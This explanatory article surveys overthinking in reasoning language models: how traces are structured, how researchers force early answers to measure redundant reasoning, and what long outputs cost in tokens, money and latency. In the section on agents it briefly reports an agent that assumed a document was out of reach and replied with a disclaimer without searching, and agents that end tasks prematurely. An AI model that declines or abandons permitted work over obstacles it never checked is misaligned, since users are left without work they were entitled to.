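# Overthinking in reasoning language models, and how to get a short answer from a long output

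## What a reasoning model writes, and where its answer is

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping a language model reach the right answer. The term applies mostly to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write extended working before they reply. This working is often useful, but it can continue long after the model has found the answer. A person or program that wants a single number then has to find it in a long text that may contain several.

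A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and vendors charge for each token it reads or writes. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, including the model's own, so the working a model writes can change the answer that follows. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. To find the share of the whole population with at least four, the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2%, and picks the matching option.

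Researchers call such step-by-step working a chain of thought. At first they prompted models for it with phrases such as "Let's think step by step", and the chains were short. Those that Lanham and colleagues collected averaged four sentences. Reasoning models write far more, and OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

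The difference comes from training. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. Over many attempts, it makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that ended in right answers and less likely to produce those that ended in wrong ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an open model trained with this reward and an equally weighted one for putting the working between two tags. The model's working grew longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in it.

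### The parts of an output

In the simplest case, the output has three parts, in this order: a reasoning trace, where the model works through the problem; an end-of-thinking marker, usually a closing tag; and a response addressed to the user. The final answer is the short result the user asked for, such as a number, an option letter, or a yes or no, wherever it appears in the output.

*Don't Overthink It*, a survey by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), describes the output as a sequence of reasoning units c₁, c₂, …, cₜ followed by a final answer y. Most real outputs are less tidy. The response usually puts the answer inside sentences, and the trace has often stated an answer already, sometimes more than one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that the model typically defines the problem and breaks it into parts, then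 goes through rounds of reconsideration before it settles on a decision. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often open a new round.

Markers differ between models. According to the documentation of LightLLM, a program for running language models, Qwen3 puts its trace between a pair of tags, while gpt-oss labels one stretch of text "analysis" and another "final". Software that separates the trace from the response has to use the right convention for the model. Qwen's sample code splits the output at the last end-of-thinking marker, with the trace before it and the response after it. If there is no marker, the code treats the whole output as the response, so the user's program would receive a trace cut off by a length limit as if it were the response.

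Some vendors separate the trace from the response themselves. DeepSeek's *thinking mode* guide shows the two in separate fields. OpenAI withholds the text of the trace but reports its token count and bills those tokens as output. If a request runs out of tokens before the model writes any visible text, the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no response. OpenAI's recent models can also write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, so output doesn't always follow the order of trace, marker and response.

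Users can influence the length of the trace through an effort setting, which makes a model reason more or less. OpenAI's settings run from none to max, though not every model accepts every value. Anthropic's *Effort* guide lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from low to max, and describes effort as a signal about behaviour, not a strict token budget. At a low level the model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than at a high one. A hard cap on tokens is a separate control. Effort also "barely changes" the length of Fable 5.2's replies, so a user who wants a shorter reply has to ask for one in the prompt.

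### One output and three complaints

Here is an invented output. The question is how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The right answer is 95. The trace has four steps:

1. "From 9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes, and from 10:40 to 11:15 is another 35. That makes 95 minutes."
2. "Wait, I should check this by subtracting the times."
3. "1115 − 940 = 175, which is 1 hour and 75 minutes, or 135 minutes."
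4. "The two methods disagree. Subtraction is more direct, so I will go with 135."

After the end-of-thinking marker comes the response: "The train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The journey takes 135 minutes, not 95."

People may complain about outputs like this for quite different reasons. One is that the output is too long. Suppose step 3 had subtracted correctly (11:15 is the same as 10:75, and 10:75 minus 9:40 is 1:35) and step 4 had confirmed 95. The reply would have been right, and everything after step 1 would have added time and expense without changing the answer. Verbose overthinking is continued reasoning that leaves a right answer unchanged.

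A different complaint is that the model can lose a right answer, as in the version printed above, where it reached 95 and then changed its answer to 135. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking from harmful overthinking. This example would count as harmful because continued reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

The remaining complaint is that nobody can find the answer. The model's reply is 135, but the response also contains two clock times and the number 95. Many programs look for the answer with an extraction rule, a fixed text pattern. A rule that takes the last number would return 95, the correct answer, so the output would be marked correct even though the model's reply was wrong. A rule that takes the first number would return 9. Neither mistake depends on how long the model reasoned, and a very short response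 could cause both. A perfect extraction rule would return the model's reply, 135, which is still wrong.

### Making a model answer early

In the invented trace anyone can see that the model has 95 at step 1, because it wrote the number down. Real traces often give no such sign, or mention a number in passing without committing to it. Researchers therefore stop the reasoning partway and make the model answer. The result is a forced early answer, and the procedure runs as follows:

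1. Let the model write its full output, and split the trace into steps, numbered 1 to N.
2. Keep the question and the first k steps, and discard the rest.
3. Insert the end-of-thinking marker and a short prompt that asks for the final answer.
4. Record the answer that the model gives, and compare it with the right one.
5. Repeat for every k up to N.

For the output above, the results might look like this (the answers are again invented):

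| Steps kept | Forced early answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | no |
| 1 | 95 | yes |
| 2 | 95 | yes |
| 3 | 135 | no |
| 4 | 135 | no |

Lanham and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test in 2023, cutting chains of thought after each sentence. They wanted instead to know whether the written reasoning affected the answer at all, so they compared each early answer with the model's answer after the full chain, whether or not that answer was correct.

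Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, use the version with the marker and turn it into a measure. Their critical point k* is the smallest k at which the forced early answer is right, and the redundancy of the trace is

ρ = 1 − k*/N.

In the repaired version of the train example, where the reply is 95, k* is 1 and N is 4, so ρ is 0.75, which means the model could have skipped the last three quarters of its steps. Zhai and colleagues compute ρ only for outputs whose final answer is right. This excludes the version that ends in 135, along with any other output in which the model reaches the right answer and then loses it.

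Caldarella and colleagues count both kinds of case by finding the first point at which the forced answer is right and checking whether the answer after the whole trace is also right. If it is, they class any reasoning in between as verbose overthinking. If it isn't, they class it as harmful overthinking. Their harmful-overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which a forced answer is right at some point but the final answer is wrong. They also start from k = 0, with no reasoning, whereas Zhai and colleagues start from k = 1. This matters for easy questions, which a model may be able to answer without reasoning.

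The numbers depend on how the trace is split into steps and how the prompt is worded. Caldarella and colleagues split traces at line breaks. Zhai and colleagues split at paragraph breaks and before sentences that open with words like "So" or "Wait", then merge any piece shorter than twelve words into the one before. This second rule would merge the nine-word step 2 of the train example into step 1, leaving three steps, and ρ would fall from 75% to 67% even though the output is the same. For the prompt, Caldarella and colleagues insert "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and then open the box where the answer goes, so the model can't do more working first.

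A right answer at step k shows that the model can answer correctly from there, but not that it could detect when to stop. An experimenter can find k* only by checking against the right answer, which isn't available in ordinary use. Both measures also use the first right answer, so a lucky guess counts as a solution even if the next forced answer is wrong. Lucky guesses are more likely on multiple-choice questions with long traces, because the model gets many chances to guess.

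### Where the word came from

The term "overthinking" predates reasoning models. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) used it in *Shallow-Deep Networks* to describe image classifiers, which pass a picture through a series of layers. They attached extra classifiers partway through and found that the network often had the right label before its last layer. They called the effect wasteful when the label stayed right and destructive when it then changed to a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues drew nearly the same distinction for reasoning traces.

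Researchers criticized language models for unnecessary reasoning before they called it overthinking. Chiang and Lee published *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* in January 2024, before any of the reasoning models discussed here existed. They built a dataset, GSM8K-Zero, of questions that require no calculation. They took word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, removed the closing question from each, and had ChatGPT write a new one that asked for a number already given in the text. They then dropped every item on which GPT-4 missed the intended answer, which left 2,978 of 3,500 problems. After checking 250 of these by hand, they estimated that about 85% of the set was valid.

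One item describes a sea monster that eats a ship every hundred years and has consumed 847 people over three hundred years. The question is how many people it has consumed in that time. The item already gives the answer, 847, but ChatGPT set up a geometric series and arrived at roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Chiang and Lee counted an answer as redundant if it contained a mathematical operator such as × or =. They tested seven models, then retested five of them with an added line saying they could skip the reasoning if the question was simple enough.

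| Model | Redundant answers | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation | Redundant answers when told they may skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.7% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% | 25.7% |
| Claude-2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| PaLM | 29.2% | 40.9% | 40.6% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 88.3% | 86.0% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
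| Llama-2-7b-chat | 88.6% | 80.2% | 36.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4's perfect accuracy is uninformative because GPT-4 had filtered the questions. PaLM often gave its number before calculating, which probably explains why calculating made no difference to its accuracy. The other five models were wrong much more often when they calculated. That alone doesn't prove that calculating caused the errors, because models may calculate more on confusing or faulty questions. The added line is better evidence. It raised Llama-2-7b-chat's overall accuracy from 41.4% to 68.3%, and the two larger Llama models gained about 19 and 26 points. ChatGPT gained about four points and Claude-2 almost nothing, so for the stronger models the main harm from calculating was probably the extra length.

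Chiang and Lee also had trouble finding the result among the unnecessary information when they read ChatGPT's long answers. Yet when they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to choose between a long answer and a one-line answer that were both right, the two models favoured the long one. GPT-4 picked the long answer 34% of the time even when it was wrong and the short one was right. Chiang and Lee suspected that training on preferences like these had taught models to be wordy. An outcome reward works differently, because it doesn't depend on how an answer reads.

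Chiang and Lee wrote of "redundant" calculation and "over-reasoning". The term that became common was "overthinking", which Chen, Xu and colleagues applied to OpenAI's o1 and similar models in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024). They meant using excessive computation on simple problems for minimal benefit, and their example was a model that answered "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" with thirteen successive solutions, each of them 5. Their definition did not cover wrong answers, but by August 2025 the survey by Yue and colleagues had widened the term to include reasoning that makes answers less accurate. A paper about overthinking may now be about wasted tokens, wrong answers, or both.

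## What long outputs cost the people and programs that use them

Long outputs use more tokens, so they cost more money and take longer, even when the answer is right. Researchers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how much of the reasoning is unnecessary.

### The bill

A vendor's charge for one query is

cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens),

and the output tokens include the reasoning trace. Customers tend to compare models by price alone, because vendors publish prices and nobody knows the number of output tokens until the model has finished.

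*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of using two models to answer the same question from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Both models found the right answer, 116, by much the same method.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Response tokens | 562 | 586 |
| All output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
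| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of the output | 1.43 cents | 3.70 cents |

The question is short and adds well under a tenth of a cent to either bill. GPT-5.2's price per output token is about 4.7 times Gemini's, so Gemini is cheaper as long as it writes fewer than 4.7 times as many tokens. Here Gemini wrote 12 times as many, so its answer cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-5.2's. If the vendors had charged only for the responses, Gemini's output would have cost 0.18 cents and GPT-5.2's 0.79 cents.

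Such reversals are common. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues ran eight models on twelve tasks and compared every pair of models on each task, for a total of 336 comparisons. In 32% of them, the model with the lower list price (input price plus output price) cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks.

The largest reversal, in the paper's March version, was 28-fold, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a broad knowledge test. That version covered nine tasks and found reversals in 21.8% of comparisons. Haiku's extended reasoning was off, so the 28-fold gap mostly shows how much more a model costs when it reasons than when it doesn't. On the same test, Gemini cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason. When Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with reasoning tokens free, the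 average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 comparisons. This is good evidence that reasoning tokens cause most of the reversals, but it doesn't show that the tokens were wasted, because the comparison ignores whether the answers were right.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found that reasoning makes up most of the cost of a run with reasoning switched on, with a median share of 94.7%. List prices are a better guide to actual cost when the input is long and the output short. In *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes software that picks a model for each tool-using request, input made up 58% to 86% of the cost for most models. Only the two cheapest models ranked differently by actual cost than by list price. Qwen-3.5-9B had the lower list price but cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano.

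Even the cost of asking one model one question is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues sent 60 AIME questions to three models six times each. On average, the longest trace for a question had 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, from GPT-5 Mini, while Gemini 3 Flash's ratio never exceeded 2.0. These differences largely average out over thousands of queries, but they matter to anyone budgeting for a single query.

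A more expensive run can be better value. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent one question from the 2026 AIME to Claude Sonnet 5 five times at high effort. The runs cost from less than a tenth of a cent to 39 cents, and the cheap replies were wrong while the expensive one was right. Moon chose this question as an illustration after seeing the results, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

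### Why agents multiply the cost

An agent is a model that works through a task over many turns, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. On each turn, it usually rereads the whole history. If every turn adds about the same amount of text, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so an agent that takes twice as many turns reads about four times as much.

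*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of higher effort by running eight models at different effort settings. To separate waste from useful work, it looked at the tasks that a model solved at every setting, where higher effort did not improve the success rate. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 14.7 model calls per task at low effort to 28.4 at a higher setting. The number of calls nearly doubled, but input charges rose about 3.5-fold, from 17 to 60 cents, and total cost rose from 27 cents to $1.24. In the most extreme case across all the models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

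Switching reasoning off can also be expensive. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, apparently because a little reasoning before each action reduced the number of actions it needed. Running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as running it at low effort.

Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, an economist's term for something whose value the buyer can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair. A customer whose agent succeeds at high effort sees the success and the bill, but doesn't learn whether low effort would have been enough. Costs rose with effort across most of the models and benchmarks they tested. Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort, but each task was run only once per setting, so the result for any one task is noisy.

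### Replies that stop before the answer

Because a token limit usually covers both the trace and the response, a long trace can leave no room for the response.

In the simplest case, a model reaches its output limit before it answers. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models as judges. Each model read a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. One condition allowed ten tokens of output, which is plenty for a one-word verdict. Three of the models, all reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 family, always write a trace first, so they used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict. Laddha and colleagues therefore tested these three only with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

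The ordinary Phi-4 model matched the answer key 89.55% of the time within ten tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning, built on the same base model, reached 88.24% with the larger limit. For this job, the reasoning trace made a short limit unusable and didn't improve accuracy. When the two models graded the overall quality of conversations, however, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores agreed much better with those of larger models than Phi-4's did.

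A token limit that is long enough for an ordinary answer can also be too short for a reasoning model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B grade-school mathematics problems with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning trace used all 256 on average, leaving none for the response, and accuracy was 8.4%. In a separate series with reasoning off, the same model scored 51.55% at 256 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024. Someone who saw only the 8.4% might mistake the effect of the limit for an inability to do simple arithmetic.

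How often this happens in practice depends on the model and on the limit:

- *Same question, different history* (2026), which compares models' answers across languages, reports that GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases under a fixed limit, and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. With reasoning off, and a higher limit for MiniMax, the rates rose to about 95% and 99%.
- In the coding tests in *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 single runs. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna never reached it.
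- Moon made 360 calls to Claude and GPT models on AIME questions with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and none ran out. A few had done so on one question in earlier trial runs.

So a generous limit mostly solves the problem for the commercial models here, but one open model still ran out of tokens in 150 of 500 runs with a limit of 128,000. Raising that limit to 250,000 increased the model's score by only 3.2 points, to 70.0%. One reason may be that many of the runs that hit the limit already contained a complete solution. Only 35 of the 500 runs contained no code, so at least 115 of the 150 that ran out had written some.

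### Waiting for the answer

Each token takes time to generate, so a user who can't see the trace has to wait until it is finished. Moon timed 20 AIME questions sent one after another. The median wait was 7.8 seconds for GPT-5.6 Terra and 17.8 seconds for Claude Fable 5, both at their default effort. The worst delay can be much longer than the median. Fable's slowest reply took 482.9 seconds, about eight minutes, and a program that gives up after a minute would have lost it.

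OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide suggests asking the model for a short preamble before it reasons further. Users then see some text sooner, but the answer still comes after the reasoning.

For most questions a late answer is still a right answer. In a live game it may not be. Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, had three models play League of Legends, a team battle game that carries on while the model reasons. Each model received a screenshot, reasoned about it, and sent mouse and keyboard actions. There were 36 tasks, such as buying a particular item or defeating an opponent, with time budgets of 5 to 20 minutes. Two experienced human players showed that all 36 were possible. The models did much worse:

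| Model | Effort | Tasks completed | Mean wait per response | Mean responses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low | 25.0% | 7.47 s | 43.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 25.0% | 8.39 s | 37.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 16.7% | 16.67 s | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 13.9% | 8.90 s | 42.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 11.1% | 11.44 s | 33.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 11.1% | 10.26 s | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | low | 5.6% | 2.81 s | 89.8 |
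| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | medium | 2.8% | 3.05 s | 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | high | 0.0% | 4.67 s | 77.0 |

Every model completed fewer tasks at high effort than at low. The obvious explanation is that slower responses leave less time to act, and it fits Astra best. At high effort, Astra waited more than twice as long per response and had far fewer chances to act. In one medium-effort run, it received a screenshot of its character in a fight and took 144.6 seconds to respond. The character died about 16 seconds after the screenshot. Astra then clicked on a point in the fight, and the next screenshot showed an inactivity warning at that point.

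The evidence that delay caused the failures is weaker than it looks from the table. Astra dropped from nine tasks to six, but each task was run only once, so the drop could easily be chance. Sol was slightly faster at high effort than at medium and completed the same number of tasks. DeepSeek's model was the fastest of the three but performed the worst, and in one recorded game it kept clicking in the wrong places. Yu doesn't claim that delay caused the failures. A better test would slow down one model's responses without changing its reasoning and check whether it completed fewer tasks.

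### Agents that think when they should act

An agent can also do worse by reasoning about something it could simply check. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron et al., 2025), a study of agents on software tasks, describes this problem and names three patterns, which a scoring prompt printed in *ADORA* (2026) also uses. In analysis paralysis, the agent plans heavily when it should be interacting with its environment. In rogue actions, it sends several actions at once without waiting for the result of the first. In premature disengagement, it ends the task too early, for example because it is overconfident in its solution.

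*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent reasoned instead of using its tools. In the first, the agent had to find a one-word answer in an online document. It reasoned that the document was probably out of reach and replied with a disclaimer, without running a search. In the second, the agent did a calculation in its reasoning trace and got it wrong, while the same agent without reasoning used the code tool and got it right. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

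The problem with newer agents is often instead that they take many actions that may be unnecessary. In the software repairs that Sun and colleagues studied, higher effort nearly doubled the number of model calls, and the agents devoted a larger share of their work to checking. OpenAI warns in its guide to GPT-5.5 that higher effort can lead to overthinking and unnecessary searching when a task has weak stopping criteria or open-ended access to tools.

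Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tried to measure directly how much of an agent's record is unnecessary. They had a language model mark padding, repetition of known information and duplicate fetches. They counted failed explorations separately, because an agent often can't know in advance that an approach will fail. Then they deleted marked text from the records of Kimi K3, a model whose traces are fully visible, and let the agent continue.

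On software tasks, the deletions made no difference to the success rate, whether they came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. On a set of general tool-using tasks, deleting the marked text after the first turn cut the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%, but later deletions caused no such drop. Removing marked text continuously while the agent worked allowed Zeng and colleagues to cut 41% to 46% of its reasoning and largely preserve its performance.

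To check whether the deletions changed the agent's next action, they also sampled 16 continuations with the marked text and 16 without it. On the software tasks, the next action shifted significantly in 3.0% of turns, compared with 25.0% when they deleted all the earlier reasoning. Their test would flag about 5% of turns by chance, so 3.0% is hardly evidence of an effect. On the tool-using tasks, the figures were 10.5% and 37.9%, so some of the text marked as waste there probably still affected what the agent did.

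## The view that most of the reasoning is surplus

Some researchers argue that most of what a reasoning model writes makes no difference to its answer. They think the model usually reaches its answer early and spends the rest of the trace repeating or checking it. If so, users are paying for a lot of text they don't need, even on fairly hard questions.

Researchers have tested this by reading traces to find where an answer first appears, and by cutting traces short to see what the model answers at that point. Both methods need the full text of the trace, so the figures below all come from open models.

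### Where the right answer first appears

The thirteen solutions to "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. Chen and colleagues published that example in December 2024. They also tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of math questions: ASDIV (elementary school), GSM8K and MATH-500 (500 competition problems). They had another model divide each output into solutions, stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer.

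Most outputs contained two to four solutions. When an output contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. That first solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution averaged 287 tokens, or 38.7% of the output.

The models also wrote more solutions for easier questions. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.0 on the two hardest. If the extra solutions were meant to catch mistakes, we would expect more of them on the harder questions.

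Chen and colleagues proposed two measures of this waste. Outcome efficiency is the share of an output's tokens that the model has written by the time it first reaches the right answer. For a set of Q questions,

outcome efficiency = (1/Q) × Σ σᵢ × Fᵢ/Tᵢ,

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in output i, Fᵢ is the number up to the first right answer, and σᵢ is 1 if the output contains a right answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the "2 plus 3" output, the first solution takes 39 of the 901 tokens, so outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

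A defender of long outputs could reply that solving a problem by a second method is a useful check, even if the answer stays the same. Process efficiency allows for this by counting every solution that uses a new method:

process efficiency = (1/Q) × Σ Dᵢ/Tᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the number of tokens in solutions whose method has not appeared earlier in the output. GPT-4o sorted the thirteen solutions into seven methods:

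| Method | Solutions | Tokens in the first of them |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the arithmetic fact | 1, 6, 11 | 39 |
| Breaking the sum into smaller steps | 2, 5 | 109 |
| Counting objects | 3, 4 | 39 |
| Checking by subtraction | 7 | 29 |
| Using algebra | 8 | 29 |
| Converting to binary or Roman numerals | 9, 10 | 19 |
| Considering special settings, such as modular arithmetic | 12, 13 | 59 |

The last column adds up to 323, so process efficiency is 323/901, or 35.8%. This measure is generous, because even adding 2 and 3 in Roman numerals gets full credit, but nearly two thirds of the output still counts as repetition.

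Ordinary questions produced less extreme results:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Tokens per output | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | ASDIV | 96.9% | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GSM8K | 94.8% | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500 | 93.0% | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ASDIV | 97.1% | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
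| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 96.4% | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 96.4% | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

Roughly half of the tokens came after the first right answer. Outputs with no right answer count as zero, which slightly lowers the outcome figures. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that wrote one solution per question, scored 95.6% on ASDIV with 166 tokens. QwQ used more than four times as many tokens and scored 1.3 points higher. On MATH-500, Llama scored only 75.4%, so the case that the extra reasoning is surplus is clearest on easy questions.

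Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured nearly the same thing in steps. Their ratio of the first correct step is the number of the step where the right answer first appears, divided by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. In one example, the model derived the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more.

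Huang and colleagues tested three small models on MATH-500. They report on their project page that more than 80% of correct outputs had a ratio below 1, meaning that the model continued after reaching the answer. The average ratio was about 0.6, so about 40% of the steps came after the answer. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, was not substantially better at stopping than a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

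These measurements cover only outputs that contain a right answer, but checking should be most useful when the first answer is wrong. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) included those cases. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that proposed an answer, whether right or wrong. People checked 426 of the marked answers and agreed with 94% of them.

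Kang and colleagues call the text between one proposed answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections either repeated the previous answer or replaced a right answer with another right one. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

Depending on the model, 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens came after the first proposed answer, and they raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A few points can matter on a hard exam, but the gain is small for the number of tokens used. As in the earlier study, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

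Kang and colleagues also cut traces off at one of the proposed answers and had the model write its reply from there. The reply differed from the proposed answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They had selected traces that proposed the right answer more than six times, so one would expect the answer to be stable. For such traces, the later checking was almost never needed to get the same reply.

### How early the model could have answered

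Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can show whether it could answer before it wrote an answer down. Zhai and colleagues used this method to compute the redundancy ratio, which is the share of a trace's steps that come after k*, the first step at which the forced answer is correct.

Four models each attempted 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, producing three traces per problem. Of the 2,520 traces, only the 1,880 that led to a right answer were counted. Each trace was limited to 8,192 tokens, and a model that ran out before answering could not be right, so the sample probably lacks many of the longest attempts.

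Zhai and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model. They showed it the same opening steps and asked for the final answer.

| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, outside decoder | MATH-500, own answer | MATH-500, outside decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
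| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

When the models answered for themselves, redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the median k* was 1, so the first step was enough in at least half of the correct traces. Measuring redundancy in words instead of steps changed it by less than five percentage points.

These figures are much higher than the 17% to 48% of tokens that Kang and colleagues found after the first proposed answer. One reason is that Zhai and colleagues start counting earlier, when the model could give the right answer if forced to, while Kang and colleagues start when the model first writes an answer. Between those two points, the model may write a full derivation that it turns out not to need.

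The outside decoder gave lower figures, from 31% to 60%. The gap was largest for Qwen3, at nearly 60 points on each problem set. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is especially good at extracting an answer from its own style of trace. Alternatively, Qwen3 may be able to solve many of these problems with little or no written reasoning, so its first step doesn't need to contain much. In that case the trace is still surplus for Qwen3, but a different decoder could not recover the answer from that step alone.

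Two traces from DeepSeek-R1 show how much the ratio can vary. In one problem, the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b, and the task is to find a + b. The logarithm is defined for every x except 0, so a, b and their sum are all 0. R1 established this in its first step, and the forced answer was already right. It then wrote 85 more steps, for a redundancy of 98.8%, in which it derived the result again from several angles and considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm and whether the expression could be read as a logarithm of 2 to base x.

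The other problem was to convert a number from one base to another. R1 wrote 45 steps. Each step advanced the calculation, and the forced answer was wrong until the last step, so the redundancy was 0%. A model that writes far too much on one problem may therefore write no more than it needs on another.

Harder problems generally left less surplus. MATH-500 grades its problems from level 1 to level 5, and redundancy fell between those levels for every model:

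| Model | Redundancy at level 1 | Redundancy at level 5 | Mean k* at level 1 | Mean k* at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 58.9% | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 84.7% | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73.1% | 46.1% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.9% | 82.6% | 1.0 | 30.5 |

The fall was not perfectly steady. DeepSeek-R1's redundancy rose slightly up to level 3 before dropping, and Qwen3's peaked at level 2. The models needed many more steps on the hardest problems, but they also wrote much longer traces, so a large part of each trace remained surplus. The waste is therefore not confined to easy questions like "2 plus 3".

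Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from traces and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for 0.9% of the deleted steps on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. This is weaker evidence than the cutting test because the later steps stay in place, and they often repeat the deleted step's result or state the final answer.

### When the answer stops changing

Lucky guesses can inflate the redundancy ratio. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked instead for the last time the answer changed. They made the model answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence of the trace, and they call the resulting sequence of answers an answer trajectory. Their method doesn't require the right answer, so it also works on questions the model gets wrong.

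They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. In those queries, the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

To get these figures, Datta and colleagues had to deal with brief flips, where the forced answer changes for a sentence or two and then changes back. The models typically produced between one and six flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. A flip near the end would make the model appear to have settled late, even if it had given the same answer for nearly the whole trace.

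They removed flips with a rule called hold-for-k smoothing. The smoothed answer changes only when a new answer has appeared k times in a row, and until then the old answer stands. Here is an invented trajectory for a multiple-choice question, with k set to 3:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
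| Smoothed answer | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The forced answer changes three times and the smoothed answer once. Smoothing removes the switch to B because it lasted only one sentence. The switch to D remains but appears two sentences late, because the rule requires a third D. On numerical questions, smoothing cut Qwen3-4B's average number of changes from 7.15 to 1.64.

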